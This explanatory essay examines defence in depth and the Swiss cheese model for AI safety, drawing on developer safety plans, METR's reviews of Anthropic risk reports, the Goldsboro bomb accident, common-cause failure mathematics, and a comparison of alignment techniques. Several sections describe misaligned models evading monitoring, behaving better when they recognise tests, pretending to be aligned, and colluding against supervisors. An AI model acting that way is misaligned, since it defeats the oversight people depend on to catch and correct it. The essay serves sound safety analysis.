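In the full report of January 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that defence in depth was unlikely to suffice on its own. They also discussed how competitive pressure can lead companies to neglect risk management. That pressure works like a latent condition, since a company in a hurry may cut testing, monitoring and security at the same time. The report treats competition and layers of defence as separate topics and does not connect them.

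The 2026 edition illustrated defence in depth with a Swiss cheese diagram, in which several layers compensate for one another's flaws. The word "compensate" is closer to the wording of Hendrycks and colleagues than to "independent," the word used in 2024. Over two years, the experts added more qualifications to the principle and gave it a more memorable picture. Their layers can include safeguards from a model's training through its release and later monitoring.

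Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, defined a layer much more narrowly, as a check that operates while an AI agent is running. An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks. In August 2024 Shamsujjoha and colleagues published a taxonomy of these checks, called guardrails, which they later retitled *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*. They sorted the guardrails by the quality they protect, such as privacy, by the stage at which they act, and by what they examine, such as a goal, a plan or a tool. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, one guardrail might check the request, another the agent's plan, and another the confirmation it sends back.

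A taxonomy of running checks helps a software engineer decide where to put them, but it leaves out the part of Reason's theory that he considered most important. It doesn't cover the budget, the staffing or the manager who set an alarm threshold too high, because these are all outside the software. Putting checks in different places also doesn't make them independent. Checks on a plan and on a final answer can both fail because the same team wrote them with the same attack in mind.

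A count of layers therefore means little without a definition of "layer". An agent with four guardrails has four layers in the CSIRO scheme, but might have only one in a list like Muehlhauser's.

### Why the picture appealed

Developers have no single safeguard that they know to be reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted AI with nuclear reactors, which still have accidents even though engineers understand them well and test them to extremes. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, and the people who build AI systems still largely don't understand their inner workings. Flaws can also go unnoticed for years. After a computer beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, many people thought AI had mastered the game. Researchers later found a weakness in KataGo, another very strong Go program, that allowed human amateurs to beat it consistently.

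Ee and colleagues started from the same difficulty. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't list all the ways it might cause harm, and no single defence is foolproof. Several imperfect safeguards are therefore more attractive than one, and a picture in which every slice has holes makes it easy to admit that each is imperfect. A researcher whose method catches perhaps half of the problems can present it as a useful slice without claiming that it solves AI safety.

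By the time AI researchers used the picture, the pandemic had also made it familiar to many of their readers. In October 2020 Ian Mackay, a virologist at the University of Queensland, drew a Swiss cheese model of protection against respiratory viruses. Some slices were things individuals could do, such as wearing a mask and keeping their distance, while others, such as testing, ventilation and financial support, depended on governments and institutions. The drawing spread widely online and in newspapers.

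Mackay's version improved on Reason's in one way, by later adding a "misinformation mouse" that eats holes in the cheese. Reason had once added a mouse too, but Mackay's stands for a particular cause. Someone who has read that the virus is harmless may refuse the mask, the test and the vaccine, so the mouse comes close to showing a common cause of holes in several slices.

The pandemic better explains why readers recognised the picture than why AI researchers chose it. Muehlhauser and Ee et al. traced their ideas to nuclear power, aviation and computer security, where layered defences were common long before 2020.

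### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted

In 2025 two leading developers described plans for keeping advanced AI safe that relied on defence in depth. OpenAI made it one of the principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March. The company said it would stack safeguards so that a safety incident could occur only if all of them failed. Its examples included training models to resist hostile inputs, monitoring them after release, and information security.

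That claim holds only for safeguards that protect against the same harm. Information security can stop a thief from copying a model, but it can't stop an ordinary customer from getting dangerous advice from it. A company with ten safeguards may have only two or three against a particular hazard, and only those would have to fail for the harm to occur.

Google DeepMind was more explicit about how its layers relate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Rohin Shah and colleagues in April 2025, describes two lines of defence against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first is to train and supervise the model well enough that it is not misaligned. The second is designed on the assumption that the first has failed, and limits the harm by monitoring what the model does and restricting its access to other systems.

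This assumption is useful because it prevents the kind of complacency in Leveson's story about the fuel gauge, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Unlike a corroded tank, a misaligned model might also try to get around the monitoring. If the first line of defense fails, the second can therefore be more likely to fail too, even if separate teams built them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted defence in depth, a design principle that does not depend on Reason's Swiss cheese model, which is a way of explaining accidents. Nuclear engineers followed the principle for decades before Wreathall drew planes on a napkin, and a developer could follow it today while using STAMP to investigate accidents. Leveson's objections to the model therefore do not refute the companies' plans, although the problem of layers that fail together affects those plans just as much.

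### How one developer's safety claim fared under review

It is easier to write a plan to use many layers of safeguards than to argue that they work. Anthropic attempted such an argument in August 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about its contents, the company had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The argument combined claims about what the models could do, whether they were misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Its main estimates were these:

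| What Anthropic assessed | Its estimate |
|---|---|
| The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| The models have a severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and that nobody has discovered | Very unlikely |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known, or that appears only in some contexts | Likely |
| Mitigation of catastrophic harm from undiscovered misalignment that pervades the models' behaviour | Somewhat likely |

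In the last two rows, Anthropic in effect admits that the layers are not independent. The safeguards include automated monitoring of records, reviews of code changes, and isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. Anthropic expected them to work less well in the case where its checks for misalignment had failed most badly. That seems right, and it means nobody can calculate the overall risk by multiplying two average failure rates.

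The estimate in the second row has a similar structure. Anthropic gave four reasons for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of the current models' training, and tests of those models. Each reason alone made undiscovered misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they made it "very unlikely". Reasons add up in this way only if they don't share a flaw. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would, could undermine both the tests of the current models and some of the experience with earlier ones.

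Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

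METR's confidence came more from the weakness of the threat (the arrow in the picture) than from the strength of the safeguards (the slices). A reader who knew only that Anthropic had many safeguards and that outside reviewers agreed the risk was low could easily have thought the safeguards were the main reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't establish how well the safeguards worked. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, without altering any conclusions. The veto might have encouraged a flattering review, so the criticisms are probably sincere.

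METR had reached similar verdicts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited model capabilities. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, was "very low but not negligible". But it noted that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour and that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

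Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that included its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone.

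Weeks without an incident are evidence that the overall risk is not high, but they don't show which safeguard is responsible, or whether any is. A layer can have a hole for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that the company had disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. Because of the gap, the company revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

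Limited capabilities are also a poor substitute for safeguards because developers are working to remove the limits. A more capable model could do more damage and might be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors. Greater capability would then be a common cause that increases the hazard and opens holes in several layers at once. Anthropic listed some of these possibilities among the limitations of its argument, including stronger covert capabilities than it believed, sudden changes as models grow, and more evaluation awareness than it had detected.

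In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access to the company's data than before, again supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

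## The Goldsboro bomb of 1961: what independence between layers is worth

Ee and colleagues began their case for defence in depth in AI with a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. In their account, the fall disengaged one mechanism on one of the bombs, the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, and only the last held. They took the accident as a warning against relying on a single layer, or "even just a handful". The historical records support most of this account but suggest a different lesson. Many devices had to operate before the bomb could explode, but a single event could operate nearly all of them.

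### How one crash set off a whole sequence

Both weapons were Mark 39 bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes a 1987 review of the accident from Sandia, the American laboratory that specialises in preventing unintended nuclear detonations.

Each bomb had an arming pin that came out only if pulled sideways, so a fall alone should not have removed it. But the crew had to be able to arm the bombs from the cockpit, so a lanyard ran to each pin. As the aircraft twisted apart, the weapons bay bent enough to pull the pin out of one bomb. Its removal armed a generator, which began to power the bomb when it fell from the bay and a cable pulled free. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, and batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. According to the review,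 all these steps followed "as a natural consequence" of the bomb falling with its generator armed.

The remaining device was the ready-safe switch, which needed a 28-volt signal controlled from the cockpit. Nobody had sent one, so the switch stayed on "safe" and the bomb did not explode.

The devices that operated had mostly checked the same thing. The pressure switches responded to the bomb's height, and timers of this kind ensured that a bomb had cleared the aircraft before it armed. Neither could distinguish a deliberate drop from an accidental one, so five more devices like them would probably have operated too. The ready-safe switch held because it needed an input that the crash did not supply.

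The switch was not especially reliable. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, engineers mention "some 30-some incidents" in which switches of this kind had operated inadvertently. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises a laboratory report, written the month after the crash, that gives another reason to doubt the switch. The other bomb at Goldsboro fell without a parachute, its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and it was not close to a nuclear explosion. But the impact turned its switch to "armed" and broke the contacts that the switch needed to work.

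Michael Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, denies that the first bomb was one step from exploding. Before the switch could turn, two crew members had to apply power from the aircraft at a specific voltage and current for a specific time. This is a good argument against the idea that a stray spark could easily have armed the bomb. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, probably exaggerated when he said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion. But Maggelet describes how the switch was supposed to turn, and the other incidents show that it sometimes turned in other ways.

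Maggelet's title refers to nineteen steps, while Ee and colleagues count four mechanisms. The physicist Ralph Lapp, quoted in *Brush with Catastrophe?*, counted six, of which the fall had set off five. Any of these numbers could mislead someone who did not know which steps would follow from the same event. In 1958, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon had "four separate control mechanisms".

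The lanyards were a latent condition, and a programme to remove them was already under way when the aircraft crashed. An earlier decision to build weapons that held their nuclear material and explosives together mattered more. Crews had once kept the two physically apart until they armed the bomb, which made an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible. In the late 1950s the United States gave up this safeguard and relied on several partial ones, because it wanted weapons ready for immediate use. Dulac and colleagues would have preferred the older approach, since they recommend removing a hazard over adding layers of protection against it.

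### The probability that every layer fails

Let F1, F2 and F3 stand for the failure of three layers. The probability that all of them fail is

**P(all fail) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1, F2)**

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that layer 2 fails given that layer 1 has failed, and the third is the probability that layer 3 fails given that both of the others have. The formula holds for any three layers, however they are connected and in whatever order we number them.

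If the layers are independent, P(F2 | F1) = P(F2) and P(F3 | F1, F2) = P(F3), and the formula reduces to P(F1) × P(F2) × P(F3). At Goldsboro, several of the later factors were close to one, because once the generator was armed and the bomb was falling, the pressure switches and the timer were almost certain to operate, no matter how rarely they did so in storage.

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

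Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three layers 1% of the time, and that they fail independently of one another the rest of the time. Each layer still fails in 10% of cases overall. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Find how often a layer fails when the common cause is absent.** Call this probability q. The common cause accounts for 1% of cases, so 0.01 + 0.99q = 0.10. This gives q = 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.09%.
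2. **Find how often all three fail without the common cause.** This is 0.99 × q³, or about 0.07%.
3. **Add the common cause.** The total is 1% + 0.07%, or about 1.07%.

Joint failure is now almost eleven times as likely as under independence. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind changes the second step to 0.99 × q⁴, or about 0.007%, and lowers the total only to about 1.01%.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause | Chance that the newest layer fails when all the earlier ones have |
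|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 94% |

The last column gives the conditional probabilities from the formula for the system with the common cause. A fourth layer that stops nine out of ten hazards on average would stop only about one in sixteen of those that got past the other three, because the common cause is nearly always the reason they got through. Halving the frequency of the common cause would help far more than adding the fourth layer. It would reduce the probability that the original three all fail to about 0.59%.

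Testing the layers for independence in pairs isn't always enough either. Imagine two checks that each fail half the time, independently, and a third that fails exactly when the first two have the same result. Any two of these checks are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth that full independence would give. Real layers will rarely fit this pattern, but the example shows why the formula's last factor has to be conditional on both earlier failures.

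### How engineers allow for common causes

None of this would surprise a reliability engineer. The simplest standard method is the beta-factor model, in which the Greek letter β stands for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each component fails with probability Q, the common cause has probability βQ and the remaining failures have probability (1 − β)Q. For n components, the chance that all fail is roughly

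**βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ**

In the example, Q is 0.1 and the common cause has a probability of 0.01, so β is 0.1. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³, which is again about 1.07%. Adding components shrinks only the second term, so no amount of redundancy can reduce the total below the probability of the common cause. Harry Jones made this point in a presentation for NASA, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025). He estimated that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, as in the example, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

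The model assumes that a common cause always defeats the whole group. This is often too pessimistic, since a flood might reach two pumps and leave a third dry. Analysts of American nuclear plants therefore mostly use more detailed models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that counts how many components fail in each event. If a plant has three pumps, this model uses separate estimates for events that disable one, two or all three. The estimates come from a database of failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

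How often pumps fail together also depends on the cause. In one set of estimates for motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events involve two pumps, but the share is about 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. A single value of β can hide such differences.

Engineers can see some dependencies in the design and don't need to estimate them statistically. Ma and colleagues recommend that when one digital controller runs several pumps, the plant's risk model should include that connection directly. The Goldsboro sequence was this kind of dependency. An analyst who asked what would happen if the aircraft broke up could have traced the steps from the pin to the crush switch without knowing any failure rate.

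The mistake is therefore in assuming independence, not in calculating the risk. But a calculation needs the right data, and some accidents happen in conditions for which there are none. A 1959 Sandia study put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. That figure was little use for judging the risk from a bomb in an aircraft that was breaking up. After several more accidents in the 1960s, weapons experts set a limit on the annual risk that explicitly covered both normal and accident conditions. Yet according to the National Security Archive, a review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict the probability of a nuclear detonation in some accident conditions.

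AI developers don't have decades of records like those for pumps in nuclear plants, but researchers have begun to compare the flaws of alignment techniques and measure how often language models make the same mistakes.

### When another guard makes the others worse

In the example above, a fourth layer barely helps but does no harm. It could do harm if it made the common cause more likely. If it raised the probability of the common cause from 1% to 1.1%, and each layer still failed 10% of the time overall, all four layers would fail together about 1.11% of the time, slightly more often than the original three.

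Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that something similar could happen at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of September 2001, American authorities hurried to post more guards at power plants and weapons sites. Sagan warned that this could reduce security, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** An added component can introduce a fault that makes all the components fail. A new guard may be working for the attackers, for instance, and could let them past everyone else.
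- **Social shirking.** Guards may become less watchful because they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels better protected may take bigger risks, which use up some or all of the added safety.

The insider problem grows with the size of the force. If one recruit in a hundred would help attackers (an invented figure), a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing such a person, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance.

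Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect each other's work and thought the point applied to almost any safety-critical job. But in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), he objected that Sagan had not shown how strong these effects were. Sagan's model of shirking started with one guard who was 75% effective. Each additional guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was completely ineffective.

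Bunn then assumed instead that each new guard multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

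Both columns include shirking, but someone who believed the left one would hire two guards instead of the four suggested by the right one. Bunn found that with a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness rose to almost 100% and stayed there for any force of realistic size. He thought the multiplying versions more plausible, because experienced people use large numbers of guards at many facilities and evidently don't believe that adding a sixth makes the whole force ineffective.

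Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A plant with a larger force can also require two people for every critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Bunn argued that a single traitor among the defenders is a serious problem when five of them face three attackers, but probably not when twenty do.

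He added a danger that Sagan had not mentioned. Plants that need more guards quickly may make existing guards work longer hours, or shorten training and background checks. There was some evidence that this had happened after 2001. The new and old layers would then share a common cause of failure, the hurry to hire.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Because the simulation was built from those hypotheses, it shows that the effects they describe can occur in principle, but not how often they do. Sagan's argument is best read as a reason to test a guard force as a whole, and it doesn't establish that existing forces are too large.

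*Hot cheese* revises Reason's model to allow for effects like these. Its layers are active, so adding a defence can create a new hazard, as the nurses' bright vests and the loose piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor did. The lanyards at Goldsboro were similar, because the cord that let the crew operate a safety pin also pulled the pin out as the aircraft broke up. The revised model is more realistic than a row of passive slices, but designers still can't use it to predict which additions will create new hazards.

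### Defences that wear away unnoticed

A layer can also weaken unnoticed, because a plant with several defences carries on as usual when one of them fails. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this a fallacy of defence in depth, which managers could avoid only by taking special precautions.

Rasmussen compared this with driving through Paris at rush hour. Drivers survive because they see the effect of a mistake immediately and can correct it. A maintenance worker who leaves a backup valve closed may see no effect, and the valve may stay closed for months until another fault makes the backup necessary.

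He concluded that finding such errors sooner would do more for safety than making them rarer. Suppose a safeguard breaks once a year. If the fault lasts a month, the safeguard is out of action about 8% of the time, but if someone finds it within a day, the figure is about 0.3%. For two such independent safeguards, the time both are broken falls by a factor of roughly 900. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier would have been much less serious if it had lasted a day.

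Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why defences tend to decay in the same direction. People at work look for easier ways to do their jobs, and managers look for cheaper ones. A shortcut that weakens one defence saves time and does no visible harm while the other defences hold. He therefore argued that under constant pressure to save money, defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time".

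Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had dealt with the ship's design, its cargo, its passengers, the harbour and the timetable, each trying to save time or money in their own department. Whether one person's shortcut was safe depended on how far the others had already reduced the margin of safety, which none of them could see. He thought court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl showed a gradual drift towards an accident under commercial pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

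This differs from Leveson's story about the fuel gauge, in which she stopped checking because her husband was so reliable. Rasmussen's workers only have to get away with a shortcut, and a good second layer makes that more likely even if they don't know it exists.

Reason's concept of latent conditions already covers much of this, but Rasmussen's account also implies that someone has to inspect or test the layers that haven't been needed, because a run without accidents doesn't show which layers are sound. Rasmussen wanted managers to have visible indicators of how much margin remained, partly because a successful safety programme has no visible results and is among the first things a company cuts.

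### Why engineers still use redundancy

Redundancy has a strong record where engineers design it with common causes of failure in mind. In *Redundancy in Designs* (2006), Ted Yellman complained that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that had published Sagan's argument, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He used the service history of jet engines on large airliners to distinguish two kinds of related failure. In a cascade, one failure causes another, as when a broken engine throws fragments into its neighbour. In the other kind, something external, such as contaminated fuel, disables both engines.

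The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A shield between two engines may stop the fragments but does nothing about the fuel. Goldsboro involved both kinds. The aircraft's break-up pulled the pin and released the bomb, and the armed generator then powered the later steps.

Jones recommends using components with different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding them, and avoiding shared power, controls or locations. The ready-safe switch met part of this standard, because the signal it needed came from the cockpit rather than the bomb's own generator. At Goldsboro, this one layer with an independent signal gave more protection than all the devices that responded to the fall.

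Data from American nuclear plants suggest that common causes are not a fixed limit on what redundancy can achieve. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, about 33 a year, and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, about three a year. Complete failures of a component group fell from five a year to one every two years. These counts don't show how much of the improvement came from better design, better maintenance or changes in reporting. The decline has also left analysts with too few failures from which to estimate future ones.

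Records of equipment failure are a weaker guide when somebody is trying to defeat the safeguards. Bunn pointed out that a security system faces intelligent people who may think of an attack that its designers did not. Unlike a flood, these attackers have every reason to look for a weakness that several layers share. Bunn therefore wanted data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a real facility, with tests designed by teams independent of the guards. Such exercises measure how the layers perform together, though the guards know when an exercise is taking place and may be more alert than usual.

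## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined whether seven techniques for preventing misalignment would fail under the same conditions. As far as they knew, nobody had studied this question in its own right before. Their comparison was theoretical. Mock attackers can test how a power plant's defences perform together, but nobody can run such an exercise against AI systems that don't exist yet. Leonard Dung is a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Florian Mai works on machine learning at the University of Bonn. Their study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026.

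They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. That is ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If a common cause accounted for a tenth of each technique's failures, the beta-factor formula would put joint failure at about 1%, roughly the same rate as the single technique.

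An unreliable technique can therefore add more protection than a reliable one. Suppose a developer's existing safeguards fail together 10% of the time. A new technique that also fails 10% of the time, but in the same cases, adds nothing. One that fails half the time, independently of the rest, cuts the joint failure rate to 5%.

### The techniques and the conditions

Dung and Mai considered only techniques that work through a system's training and design. They left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, though they thought these methods promising as further layers because they work so differently. The study therefore covers only the first of Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment.

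The seven techniques are:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Many developers of language models use it by default.
- **AI feedback.** A second model does the rating, guided by principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up performing better than its supervisor.
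- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI.** Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system that explains observations and answers questions, but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
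- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the results, and the cycle repeats.

A failure mode, in the study, is a condition under which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing to provide safety. This is close to what a hole is in the Swiss cheese picture. Some failure modes affect only one kind of technique. Debate, for instance, would fail if people were easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, but another layer might still hold. Dung and Mai concentrated on seven conditions that could affect many techniques at once:

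- **Safety tax.** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs in money or performance.
- **Capability growth.** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception.** Early in its development, a model acquires a strong tendency to pretend that it is aligned.
- **Collusion.** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the people supervising them.
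- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation.** Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation.** A model that learned to behave well in training behaves badly in new situations.

In their results below, a cross means the technique is prone to the failure mode, a tick means it is not, and a question mark means they were unsure.

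| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
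| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

### Which conditions defeat a whole set

A failure mode could defeat several techniques at once if they all have a cross in its column. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these: capability growth, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation and dangerous generalisation. They differ only on collusion, which affects the other two but not human feedback, because no AI system does the rating there.

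Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the way developers now build language models. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. All three techniques belong to the second stage. If the model had already become deceptive during the first stage, it could pretend to be aligned under any of them and be rewarded for doing so.

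Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity, so it doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers, and it involves no second system for the model to collude with. But a model that was deceptive from early on might also mislead the researchers examining its internals. Debate is supposed to catch such a model, because the opposing model gains by exposing its lies.

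Adding the techniques one at a time shows how little some of them contribute on these ratings.

| Set of techniques | Conditions that could defeat the whole set |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Five |
| + AI feedback | The same five |
| + weak-to-strong training | The same five |
| + representation engineering | Early deception and dangerous generalisation |
| + debate | Dangerous generalisation |

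AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could make failure less likely under each of the five conditions, but they don't rule it out under any of them.

Representation engineering and Scientist AI are one pair in the study with no shared failure mode. The drawback of combining them is that Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for years. But a Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary model, in which case the two techniques would apply to different systems.

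Comparing rows, though, finds only single conditions under which both techniques fail, and two conditions can occur together. Extreme capability growth could defeat debate while early deception defeats representation engineering, so that neither technique works. These two conditions may tend to coincide, since the worry about deception concerns models capable enough to deceive.

### How much a cross tells

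Dung and Mai based these ratings on arguments from the literature, not measurements, and call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". By contrast, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an experiment that measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between pairs of defences.

A cross can't be turned into such a number, because the "non-negligible chance" it marks might be 5% or close to certainty. Suppose a condition occurs in one case out of ten. If it always defeats two techniques, it makes them fail together in one case out of ten. If it gives each only a 5% chance of failing, and those failures are otherwise independent, it makes them fail together in one case out of 4,000. The crosses would be the same in both situations. Counting crosses has the same weakness, since sharing one very likely failure mode is worse than sharing five remote ones. Debate and representation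 engineering might therefore be a poor pair if dangerous generalisation turned out to be common.

The crosses under capability growth also stand for two different conditions. Human feedback fails when a model is so capable that people can't tell whether its answers are true, and Dung and Mai say the speed of progress has no special relevance to this. They worry that AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could fail after a sudden jump in capability, because the latest available supervisor would be too weak for the next model. If progress were steady but went very far, human feedback could fail while the other two kept working. By their reasoning, the three techniques may therefore share four conditions instead of five, unless a jump is large enough to take a model beyond human judgement as well.

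The tick for debate under early deception is more doubtful, and the low overlap between debate and representation engineering depends on it. Dung and Mai cite mathematical results that honest debaters can win under idealised assumptions, and conclude that debate can uncover a deceptive model "if successful". But they give weak-to-strong training a cross in the same column, even though they grant that a good enough feedback process may prevent deception. By that standard, debate would probably get a cross too. They also consider collusion between debaters a central concern, and two copies of one deceptive model seem especially likely to collude. If debate got a cross, it would share two failure modes with representation engineering, and adding it to the other four techniques would remove nothing from the list of failures they share.

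Untried techniques may look better only because nobody has had much chance to find their flaws. Experimenters have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with human feedback, so there is direct evidence for that technique's cross. The cross for AI feedback is inferred from the similarity of the two techniques. Dung and Mai give Scientist AI a tick because they see no particular reason to expect the problem in a system trained so differently. That is a fair guess, but nobody has built a powerful Scientist AI to test it on.

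Safety tax stops developers from using a technique at all, whereas the other six conditions make a technique fail while it is in use. A company that won't pay for safety would therefore keep the three cheap techniques that share five failure modes, and perhaps representation engineering, but drop the more distinctive ones. The safety tax column has only two crosses, but it may decide which of the other rows matter. Safety tax is also the closest thing in the study to Reason's latent conditions, because it begins with a decision by managers.

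### Where the text and the table disagree

The study's text and table differ on two techniques. Iterated amplification has ticks under early deception and collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. A later passage also contradicts the early deception tick by listing debate and Scientist AI as the only two techniques that might escape that failure. Scientist AI has a question mark under capability growth, but the text explicitly describes this as a failure mode, because a very capable system could cause a catastrophe without having goals of its own, for example if people misused it.

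Dung and Mai (2025) had the same mismatches in the preprint and did not correct them in the published version. In the published discussion, they also imply that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, although they treat this as one of its failure modes in both the table and the detailed analysis.

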